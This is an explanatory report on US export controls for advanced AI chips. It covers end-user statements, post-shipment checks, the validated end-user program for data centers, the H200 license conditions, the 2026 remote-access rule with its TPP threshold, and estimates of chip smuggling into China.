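# End-user certification and post-shipment verification for exported AI chips

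## What are end-use certification, on-site checks and validated end users?

Governments use end-use certification, on-site checks and validated end-user status to try to control sensitive goods after export. In end-use certification, the buyer signs a declaration of who will use the goods, where and for what. In an on-site check, officials visit the buyer before or after delivery and compare what they find with the declaration. A validated end user is a buyer the government has approved in advance, so its suppliers can ship without asking permission each time. The United States has used all three to try to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China, an effort that took its present shape with export rules in October 2022.

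### The chips and the controls

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, a Californian company that first made them to draw 3D scenes in video games. Drawing a scene and training a neural network both require an enormous number of simple calculations that can be done in parallel, which a GPU does far faster than an ordinary processor. Nvidia's H100 and H200 are from the same generation. Its Blackwell chips (including the B200 and B300) and Rubin chips are newer and more powerful.

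The United States restricts AI chip exports mostly for military reasons. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Export Controls*, a guide for companies that trade with China, lists faster and more accurate military decisions, planning and logistics; electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence; and facial recognition used in human rights abuses. The policy also helps American AI laboratories keep their lead, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred from China, while the older H200 can go there under conditions. The Commerce Department is also concerned about China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", which it describes as deliberately blurring the lines between the military, universities and private companies. A seller therefore cannot easily tell whether a Chinese customer is civilian or military.

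The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. When the EAR require a license, the seller must get permission from BIS, which may refuse it or attach conditions. Exports, reexports and in-country transfers can all require a license. Shipping a server from California to Singapore is an export. Sending it on from Singapore to Malaysia is a reexport. If a company in Malaysia then hands it to another company there, or puts it to a different use, that is an in-country transfer. The EAR also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

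The exporter or reexporter must obtain the license, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in an advisory on Mondaq, but recipients must keep the goods from unauthorized destinations and users. A data-center operator that knowingly buys GPUs exported without the proper license also breaks the rules, even if the chips had already left the United States.

For years, until November 2026, advanced chips required a license if they were going to any of about 40 countries, or to a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). A Singaporean company with no such parent could buy Blackwell servers without a license, though a BIS rule has since added Singapore and four other countries to the list of destinations that require one. The need for a license therefore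 often depended on where the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered, which the seller mostly learned from the buyer.

### One server, from designer to user

Nvidia designs its accelerators but doesn't manufacture them. TSMC in Taiwan makes and packages most of them, and a chip may be tested several times and shipped more than once before it reaches a customer's data center, as Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* explains. A server maker such as Supermicro in California or Gigabyte in Taiwan builds the accelerators into servers and racks. Some of these go straight to a large customer, while others pass through distributors and resellers, and freight forwarders transport them. A data-center operator then installs the machines. The operator may own them or only rent floor space, power and cooling to a tenant who does.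 The last customer in the chain rents computing time over a network.

Each sale makes it harder for the seller to know who has the chips. Nvidia knows which server maker bought its chips, and the server maker knows who bought the server. Once a distributor has resold the server, both depend on the distributor to tell them who the new buyer is.

A November 2026 Bloomberg investigation, published in The Straits Times as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, illustrates what outsiders can learn about exported hardware after the sale. Reporters found filings in which a Chinese company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had offered a Blackwell rack as collateral for a bank loan. The rack, a GB300 NVL72, holds 72 accelerators, stands two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. The reporters entered its serial number in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte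 had made it. Gigabyte said that it complies with the law but declined to say when or to whom it had sold the rack. The maker and the latest holder are on record, but how the rack got from one to the other is unclear.

Nvidia and BIS can also lose track of a server that never leaves its declared address. Operators that only host their tenants' machines may have assumed that export controls were not their concern. Greenberg Traurig now advises them to find out which GPUs are in the building, who owns them, who has access to them and for what purpose. An operator without this information cannot report it to Nvidia or BIS.

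### A promise, an observation and a judgment

In an end-use statement, also called an end-user certificate, the signer names the final user of the goods, the place and the purpose, and commonly promises not to pass the goods on without permission. A foreign government sometimes backs the statement. For many license applications to ship controlled goods worth more than $50,000 to China, the applicant must ask the importer to obtain an End-User Statement from China's Ministry of Commerce, according to the Commerce Department. The statement records who made the claim and when, which gives officials something to compare with the facts and makes a later lie easier to prosecute. It cannot show whether the server is in the named building or in a container bound for Hong Kong.

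In an end-use check, BIS officials visit the end user or another party to the deal, such as the company that took delivery. In a pre-license check, they go before the export to judge whether the buyer is a real business that could plausibly use the goods. In a post-shipment verification, they go after the export to look for the goods. BIS may do either even if the sale needs no license. If it cannot confirm that a company is reliable, or if someone prevents the visit, BIS may scrutinize later applications involving the company more closely, or place the company on the Unverified List (foreign parties whose legitimacy it could not confirm) or the Entity List (parties to which exports need a license that BIS usually refuses). A careful check can match serial numbers to machines, which a signed certification cannot do. But officials see the site only on the day of the visit, and they cannot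 tell who is using the servers by looking at them.

BIS grants validated end-user status to a foreign company after examining it once, and American suppliers may then ship it listed items without a separate license for each sale. The Commerce Department reserves the status for companies with an established record of appropriate civil use. In 2024 BIS extended the idea from its older program to foreign data centers, as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported, and planned to list each approved data center by name and location in the EAR, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records that BIS removed the data-center version in November 2026. Approval rests on a company's past conduct and any plans it presented, which do not reliably predict changes in its owners, customers or finances. The risk of losing a valuable privilege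 gives approved companies an incentive to comply that the other instruments mostly don't create, but the privilege also makes them attractive to anyone who wants to obtain chips without scrutiny.

### Three ways for it to go wrong

A buyer may not be who it claims to be. In a case that US prosecutors brought in March 2026, three men allegedly faked end-user certifications and used phony buyers in Thailand to order servers for China, including one order of 750 servers for $170 million. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that one company's compliance controls stopped that order and that a second attempt also failed.

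Verifying a buyer's identity also means verifying its ultimate parent, because the license requirement depends on that parent. A company can have real offices, staff and money and still misstate who ultimately owns it. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, concluded that its web of owners may have ties to China. Catching a misstated parent requires checking the buyer's account against ownership records or visiting the premises before the goods leave.

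In a second kind of case, a genuine buyer receives the chips and they are then sent on elsewhere. C4ADS documented 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that travelled through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Customs figures suggest the total is larger. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* treats the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries' customs records seldom match exactly, so the gap strongly suggests smuggling but does not prove it. Neither an end-use statement signed in good faith nor a check made before the chips leave helps in these cases.

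These two failures often overlap. In the largest American case so far, prosecutors allege that Supermicro servers worth $2.5 billion went to a Southeast Asian company that could not have housed them all and that passed most of them on to China. If so, the buyer was false and the chips were also diverted. Yih-Shyan Liaw, the Supermicro co-founder charged in the case, has pleaded not guilty.

Remote use is different because the chips don't move. An Nvidia GPU can sit in the Malaysian region of Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", as the fund manager Stephen Wu put it in The Korea Times. This was generally lawful for years, but since 19 November 2026 a data center has needed a license for its chips if it gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates the threshold at roughly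 760 H100s.

The same analysis estimates that remote access supplies about a fifth of China's AI computing power, but describes the figure as illustrative. The same team's April estimate, from an older model, was more than a third. An inspector in Johor could find every server in place with the correct serial number, and the end-use statement could be accurate about location, even if customers in China were using the servers remotely. Evidence of that use is in customer contracts, ownership records and access logs, which an officer counting racks has no particular reason to open.

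### How many chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most recent estimate with a published method, puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (One H100-equivalent is enough of any chip to match the arithmetic speed of one H100.) The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, since every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a user in China. The first method added up the allegations in indictments and press investigations, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for claims that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, and scaled the result up for undetected smuggling, giving 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market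 by the volume each handles and added a margin for deals that bypass the sellers, giving 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two using a simulation that drew random values for each uncertain input. The figure excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

The least certain input is the share of smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows anything from 10 to 80 percent, so each documented chip could represent between 1.25 and 10 smuggled chips. Earlier estimates are of limited help in narrowing this range. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. That is roughly consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, but Epoch AI modelled its resale side on the CNAS work, so the two are not fully independent.

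A newer, larger estimate has weaker support. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis said that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, but it did not give a chip count. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* divided that figure by the rated power of a single chip and got 1.5 million B200s or about 2.1 million H200s. Either count would exceed the top of Epoch AI's range. But servers also use power for processors, memory and networking, so the real count could be much lower. SemiAnalysis may also have included shipments from 2026.

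Nvidia disputes this picture. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a spokesperson said the diversion in recent court cases comes to less than half of one percent, "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has. But court cases include only the diversion that investigators have caught, and the percentage depends heavily on the total used for comparison. Epoch AI's median estimate is that diverted chips make up about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and about a third of China's.

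## What must buyers and sellers of AI chips certify under US rules today?

The United States has no single end-user certificate for AI chips. What a buyer must sign depends mostly on whether the sale needs a license, because the government's standard forms are attachments to a license application. When a sale needed no license, such as one to a Singaporean company without a Chinese parent before November 2026, the buyer signed no government form. The seller could still ask for a signed end-use statement, but it chose the wording and kept the statement in its own files. Two rules from 2026 added a lot of paperwork, one for sales of older chips to China and the other mainly for sales to data centers elsewhere.

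### The forms behind a license application

The general form is the Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser, in section 748.11 of the EAR. The purchaser is the foreign company that buys the goods, and the ultimate consignee is the company that finally receives them, which may be different. They declare whether they will use the goods themselves, build them into another product or resell them. They also certify that the facts they state are true to the best of their knowledge, agree to tell the exporter if those facts or their plans change, and promise not to resell or reexport the goods in breach of the statement or the EAR. The exporter must keep its records of the sale for five years.

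For sales to China above a threshold, usually $50,000, section 748.10 also requires the exporter to obtain an End-User Statement from China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), so a government as well as a company names the end user. A single AI server easily exceeds that threshold. The servers in the alleged Thai scheme would have cost about $227,000 each.

A false statement violates the EAR even if the chips are never diverted. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also impose civil penalties of $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and can revoke licenses or cut a company off from US exports. These penalties should deter a server maker in California, which has staff and assets within reach of US courts, more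 than a shell company in Bangkok that its owners can abandon. If a buyer lies, the seller's liability often depends on what the seller knew.

### What counts as knowledge

The EAR define knowledge broadly. It covers certainty about a fact and also awareness of a high probability that the fact is true or will become true. BIS can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A sales manager who suspects that a buyer is a front and stops asking questions therefore has knowledge in the legal sense. A seller that asks reasonable questions and believes plausible lies does not. (Knowledge isn't always necessary. BIS can impose civil penalties for an unlicensed shipment to China itself even if the exporter didn't realize that it needed a license.)

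In May 2025 BIS published guidance on recognizing the diversion of AI chips. Its red flags include a customer that bought no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began; a customer whose headquarters the seller cannot locate; a data center that cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space for the equipment; and a cloud provider that cannot confirm that its users are not Chinese companies. BIS advised sellers to check a new customer's founding date and owners, and whether the data center could run the hardware. The law firm Sheppard's *BIS Buys A New Toaster* (2026) notes that the guidance pointed exporters toward scrutinizing data centers above 10 megawatts. A seller that finds a red flag has to resolve it with an explanation it can document, or else drop the sale or apply for a license.

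A seller can check some of these facts without relying on the buyer. Company registries give founding dates, and an engineer can tell from a site's power supply how many servers it could run. In the Supermicro case, the Southeast Asian buyer allegedly could not have housed all the servers it ordered, so an independent check of its premises could have revealed a problem.

A buyer's ownership is harder to check. The license requirement for buyers with Chinese parents, wherever the buyers are located, dates from November 2023 and is in section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a Biden-era plan for worldwide licensing, moved part of this requirement elsewhere in the EAR. Four months later BIS said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, leaving companies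 unsure which parts of it still applied. On May 31, 2026, BIS settled the point with guidance confirming that a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese group needs a license just as its parent does.

### H200 sales to China

The most detailed certifications apply to a narrow class of sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume that it would refuse a license to ship chips such as the H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is the measure of computing power on which most US chip rules rely. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, and AMD's MI325X is just inside the limit at 20,919.

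Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, argued that H200 sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen American technology, as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The exporter's certifications contain most of those conditions. It must:

- report how many units it has shipped to customers in the United States, give the chip's specifications and explain any change to them since launch;
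- show that the exports will not delay any American order or take foundry capacity from chips for American users;
- show that the total computing power of the product sent to China and Macau is no more than half of what American customers have received;
- confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons use, and that no such user will have remote access;
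- describe how the buyer screens its own customers, and list any intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or with parents there;
- if the buyer rents out computing power, verify that it will not pass model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) to anyone whom the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees;
- describe the physical security of the buyer's site; and
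- have an independent American laboratory test samples from every shipment before it leaves the country.

The laboratory must have no financial stake in any party to the sale. It checks the chips' performance because a seller could otherwise describe a faster chip as an H200. But it finishes its work before export and learns nothing about the buyer. Nvidia's own sales records can support the statements about American supply. The statements about remote users, customer screening and security come from the Chinese buyer, and the exporter submits them under its own name.

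BIS says that it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" by any method it considers appropriate, but it doesn't say how often or which elements are relevant. A visit to the buyer's site in China would need MOFCOM's agreement. BIS expects 100 more license applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application, which is enough time to complete a form but hardly enough to investigate a list of remote users.

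The easier path covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for a subsidiary in Malaysia, BIS still presumes it will deny the license.

### The threshold for remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) addresses a case that the requirements above do not, in which a Malaysian data center keeps its chips and rents them to a customer in Shenzhen. It took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, so companies must obey it while BIS collects comments and considers changes. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

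The new section 744.24 requires a license for advanced chips and servers if the seller has knowledge that they will go to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of a group of chips. The section covers data centers in any foreign country, including close allies. As Sheppard points out, chips in an American data center have not been exported, so the section does not stop a Chinese company from renting them there.

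BIS calculates TPP by doubling the number of multiply-accumulate operations (one multiplication and one addition) that a chip can perform in a second, in trillions, and multiplying the result by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H100 can perform about 494.75 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data center can therefore give Chinese companies access to 757 H100s, which have an aggregate TPP of 11,984,824. One more takes the total to 12,000,656 and triggers the license requirement. Newer chips reach the threshold much sooner, as Sheppard's approximate figures show:

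| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This threshold is low for the industry. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much, 26.9 million TPP a year, without a license. Passing the threshold takes 95 eight-GPU H100 servers. Each draws about 10 kilowatts, so together they need roughly one megawatt before cooling, a tenth of the size that the May 2025 guidance mentioned.

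An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting chips between buildings, because the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a physical or digital network to work as one. It's less clear whether an operator must also add up the capacity that different customers rent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) treats the question as unresolved, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track capacity for each customer group. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 700 H100s from one operator, none exceeds the threshold alone, but together they have 7,000 H100s and more than 110 million TPP. BIS could easily clarify this in the final rule.

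### What sellers must collect and pass on

BIS expects a chip seller to obtain information about how a data center screens its tenants, even though the seller usually has no contract with them, and to be able to produce that information on request. The screening must cover whether anyone in China or another restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a tenant. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, that is a red flag, and BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the problem before shipping.

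In the introduction to the rule, BIS explains that the control also covers a tenant from an unrestricted country that trains AI models for a Chinese company, helps train them, or provides models to one. Suppose an Indonesian company rents 1,000 H100s in Johor and uses them to train a model for a client in Shanghai. Neither the rental contract nor the Indonesian company's ownership records would show who the client is. The data center would have to ask its tenant, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators may have to amend their contracts to obtain such information.

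A seller that ships without a license must also give the recipient a written notice. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the notice must explain that the recipient needs BIS's authorization before using the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies, and that the recipient must follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers. The seller keeps a record of the notice, so a recipient that later breaks the rule will find it difficult to claim ignorance.

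The notice is necessary because the license requirement can arise long after delivery. If an operator lawfully buys 2,000 H100s for European customers and rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company a year later, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. The operator needs a license even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. BIS judges the seller's knowledge at the time of the sale, so the duty to recognize the change falls on the operator, which would lose revenue if BIS refused the license.

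Operators that already provided "significant" computing power to restricted companies must have a license by February 17, 2027, to continue. Applying by that date is not enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the provision does not define "significant volume". The rule also exempts computing power that a customer uses only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop. Anyone who relies on the exemption must report to BIS the customer, the TPP and the checks performed.

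Companies cannot avoid the rules by building the chips into foreign-made servers. The EAR's *de minimis* rule normally exempts foreign products with only a small share of American content, but a reexporter cannot use that exemption if it has knowledge that the chips will serve a prohibited data center.

### Licenses by country

The November rule also requires a license for advanced chips that go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. The requirement depends on the destination, so a seller needs a license even if thorough checks of the buyer found nothing wrong. BIS decides case by case, based partly on how effective the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement. It has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. Many sales to these five countries that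 used to need no government form should now include the standard statement by consignee and purchaser.

Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report its sales to them each month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any other end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. It is due on the first business day of the following month. BIS could compare the reports with customs records or with what officers find on a visit, but they will not show where the servers went a year later.

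The United Arab Emirates has a separate arrangement. According to Holland & Knight, a sale there needs a license unless everyone involved is on a list of preapproved entities. The same rule abolished the general preapproval of data centers under the validated end-user program.

### Does BIS have authority over remote access?

BIS used to hold that providing computing capacity over a network, as cloud companies do, was not subject to the EAR. It reached this conclusion in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies that used such capacity, and the Southeast Asian companies that rented it to them, built a business on that understanding.

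For new shipments, section 744.24 largely avoids the conflict. The license requirement applies to the sale of chips, which the EAR plainly cover, and the rental only determines whether that sale needs a license. The EAR have long treated nuclear, missile and chemical weapons uses the same way.

BIS has a weaker legal case when nobody ships anything. The Export Control Reform Act authorizes it to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of goods. If a data center operator in Johor signs a Chinese tenant, the chips stay in the same racks under the same owner, so BIS has to argue that the new tenant changes the chips' end use and that this amounts to a transfer.

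BIS's claim about the past is the most doubtful. The 2023 control covers chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. BIS now says this wording has always covered chips in a third country if a Chinese company was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50 percent of the data center's computing power, and it advises companies that broke the rule to come forward. But the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing services, as Sheppard observes, and the old advisory opinions supported the opposite reading, although "for" is certainly broader than "to". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". The House of Representatives also passed a Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, as Li (2026) reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The vote suggests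 that many members thought the existing law inadequate, although legislatures sometimes pass bills just to remove doubt.

Because of the dispute, a careful seller today has to ask both how much computing power Chinese companies use at a data center and what share of the total that is. A data center can fail one test and pass the other. A site with 100 H100s that rents all of them to one Chinese company has an aggregate TPP of 1.6 million, far below the new threshold, but fails the 50 percent test. A site with 10,000 H100s that rents 1,000 to Chinese companies passes the 50 percent test but exceeds the threshold.

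### Where the facts come from

Almost all of this information comes from the data center. The seller has good reason to demand it, since shipping without it may bring penalties, and can often insist because buyers have few substitutes for Nvidia's chips. This makes deception harder, because a dishonest buyer must now produce a customer list, ownership details and an account of its screening, each of which an investigator can later compare with bank records or access logs.

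The presumption of knowledge works against a data center that refuses to answer a seller's questions, but does little against one that lies convincingly. If the seller receives a complete and plausible file and nothing else looks wrong, it has no red flag to resolve and probably lacks knowledge, even if every tenant in the file is a front. BIS has told sellers to obtain "sufficient information", and nervous legal departments may well respond with a standard questionnaire. A questionnaire shows honest operators what to provide, but dishonest operators can learn the right answers from it.

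The law firm Katten recommends that contracts prohibit resale to restricted companies and include rights to audit the customer, suspend service and end the agreement. An audit right would let a supplier inspect access logs instead of relying on a description of them. But this is the firm's advice to its clients. Section 744.24 requires sellers to collect information about the data center's checks, which they can do entirely by email.

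How much BIS learns about a sale, and when, depends on the country. For a sale to a Malaysian company, BIS receives the license application before the chips ship and can refuse it or visit the buyer first. For an American company's data center in Malaysia, BIS receives a monthly report after the sale. For a German or Japanese operator with no restricted customers, the seller usually needs no license and keeps the file on the operator's tenants unless BIS asks for it.

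## How did the validated end-user program for data centers work, and why was it removed?

In most sales, BIS learns about a data center from the company that sells it chips, if at all. Under the data center version of validated end-user (VEU) status, which BIS created in October 2024, an operator would instead have shown the US government its customers, security plans and suppliers before any chips shipped, then reported on its operations every six months. BIS removed the program in November 2026 because it had become part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS rescinded as a whole. There is no public record of BIS approving a data center, so there are no results to judge the program by. The closest evidence comes from its predecessor, which covered factories in China.

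### Trusted factories in China

BIS created VEU status in June 2007 through a Federal Register rule, *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007). An ordinary license covers one exporter's sales to one buyer, but VEU status let any American exporter ship approved goods to the approved company. In exchange, the Chinese company took on duties that would otherwise fall mostly on the exporter. It had to keep records, certify that it used the goods only for civil purposes at approved sites, and accept visits from US officials.

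*Export Controls* (2008), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how BIS chose validated end users. An applicant listed the goods it wanted and where it would receive them. Commerce Department staff checked its ownership, its record with US export controls and whether the goods made sense for its business, and asked the intelligence agencies about it. The application then went to the End-User Review Committee, which includes the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments. All of them had to agree to admit a company, but a majority could remove one.

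BIS approved the first five companies in October 2007, three of them to receive chipmaking equipment or materials. Officials didn't visit any of the five first, because the committee already knew them from years of license applications. In January 2008, Export Law Blog's *Two of Five BIS Validated End Users Linked to Chinese Military* (2008) reported that two of the companies apparently had military ties, and that a member of Congress wanted to know how they had been approved. Such ties don't show that either company misused anything, but BIS was supposed to choose buyers that were almost certainly civilian.

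BIS also expected the program to free its staff to spend more time on unfamiliar buyers. The five companies accounted for 18 percent of the value of licensed trade with China in 2006, and BIS thought that five more would raise the share to 40 percent. By June 2008, however, only one of the three companies approved for chipmaking goods had received any under the program, and about 94 percent of American chipmaking equipment bound for China still went under ordinary licenses. BIS had issued three licenses for goods that no longer needed them. A Commerce official told GAO that license applications were increasing every year, so any time saved might only let the department keep up.

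On-site review was the main safeguard after approval, but China restricted it immediately. In October 2007 its commerce ministry, MOFCOM, prohibited Chinese companies from hosting foreign officials for export-control investigations without the ministry's permission. The approved companies therefore could not grant, on their own, the access they had promised the United States. MOFCOM also asked BIS to approve no more companies until the two governments had agreed on terms for the reviews.

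As a stopgap, BIS tried to use a 2004 agreement on end-use visits. Unlike the VEU rules, that agreement required an End-User Statement from MOFCOM for each shipment, so in April 2008 BIS asked the five companies to obtain the statements. Some suppliers kept using their existing licenses to avoid the extra paperwork, which undermined the program's purpose. BIS's export control officer in Beijing told GAO that she knew of no procedures for conducting a review.

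GAO recommended that the Commerce Department suspend the program in China until it had both an agreement and procedures. The department refused, arguing that the 2004 agreement was enough. In January 2009, 19 months after the program was created, the two governments reached a new agreement and reviews began, according to GAO's follow-up to *Export Controls*. The agreement is classified, so outsiders cannot tell what reviewers may see or how much notice they must give.

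The approvals did not expire or need renewal, according to the US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China*. In October 2024 the list still included subsidiaries of the American companies AMD and Applied Materials, a Boeing composites plant in Tianjin and an Intel factory in Dalian. BIS removed some names that December in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It made a larger change in 2025, when its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed Intel's Dalian company and the Chinese chip factories of the South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix, effective December 31.

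BIS said it intended to license what the factories needed to keep running, but not what they would need to expand or make more advanced chips. It presented the decision as a change of policy toward chipmaking in China. Samsung had invested heavily in a Chinese factory, assuming it could buy American equipment freely, and lost that freedom even though its own conduct wasn't the issue. Any company that plans a data center around prior approval runs the same risk.

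### What a data center had to disclose

BIS announced the data-center version on September 30, 2024. In *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), it argued that an operator should meet strict requirements once, up front, instead of having every sale reviewed. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), the Federal Register rule that contains the details, took effect on October 2. It renamed the older program, which by then covered India as well as China, "General VEU".

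A data center was eligible if it was in a country where advanced chips needed a license, unless the country was under a US arms embargo. Data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were therefore eligible, while those in China were not. The approval covered nearly everything on the US control list that a data center needs, including chips, networking equipment, and security equipment. It excluded military items and goods controlled for missile or crime-control reasons.

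The operator, or an exporter that wanted to sell to it, applied to BIS. The application had to contain the same information as one for the older program and much more besides. Unless the law or some other exceptional circumstance prevented it, the applicant had to list its current customers and its potential ones. It had to disclose any business or corporate relationship with organizations on the Entity List and several other US blacklists. It also had to describe:

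- the guards, monitoring and access restrictions at each site, and which employees could reach the machines in person or over the network;
- its cybersecurity plan, including how it logged activity and how it would investigate and report an incident;
- how much computing power each intended use required;
- if it was a cloud provider, how it identified its tenants and controlled their access;
- its network and the companies that serviced it; and
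- how it kept prohibited suppliers and equipment out of its supply chain.

The requirement to match computing power to its intended use is probably the most useful of these for catching diversion. If an operator requests 20,000 chips but can justify only 5,000, officials can notice the discrepancy and question it before anything ships.

BIS said that an interested company's national government would also need to contact the Commerce and State Departments and give assurances about safe and secure use of the technology. The press release said only that the program "may include" such assurances. Officials would also consider how well the host country enforced its own export controls. Involving governments addressed the problem that GAO had found in China, where companies agreed to visits but their government then obstructed them. It also meant that a company could meet all its own requirements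 and still be delayed by its government.

The same committee of four departments decided on applications under its existing procedures. It considered whether a site needed a visit before approval, but a visit wasn't compulsory. If it approved an application, BIS sent the operator a letter listing the goods it could receive and the conditions it had to meet. BIS tailored the conditions to the risk. Its examples included barring access for anyone working for a company on the Entity List and limiting the computing power the operator could provide to companies or countries of concern.

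That last condition would have let BIS limit remote access by consent, two years before it issued a general rule. BIS's authority over cloud services is disputed, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had supported a bill to expand that authority. An operator that accepted the limit in exchange for license-free chips would have had little ground to argue that BIS lacked the power to impose it. But BIS could limit remote access this way only for operators that applied.

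### Duties after approval

Before the first shipment, the exporter had to obtain a certification from the operator about end use and compliance. The operator then had to report to BIS by January 15 and July 15 each year. The reports were to cover the controlled equipment it had, when each item arrived and who received it, how the operator was using its computing power, and who its customers were and what they were doing with that power. If honest, these reports would have shown BIS any change in customers within about six months, whereas an end-use statement records only intentions at the time of sale.

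BIS could also have checked part of each report against other records. Companies that reexported chips to an approved data center had to file their own reports on quantities and values, and American exporters file shipment data with the government. If suppliers had shipped 10,000 accelerators and the operator reported 8,000, BIS would have known something was wrong. The customer list was harder to verify. An operator could have hidden a Chinese tenant by listing a front company, and BIS would have had to examine contracts or access logs on site to find out.

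Approved operators had to let officials review their records and visit their sites on request. They could move equipment only between their own approved sites and needed separate permission to send it abroad. Both applicants and approved operators had to tell BIS promptly about any significant change to the information in their applications. BIS could revise, suspend or revoke an approval in whole or in part. Unsuccessful applicants faced no formal penalty and could still buy chips under individual licenses.

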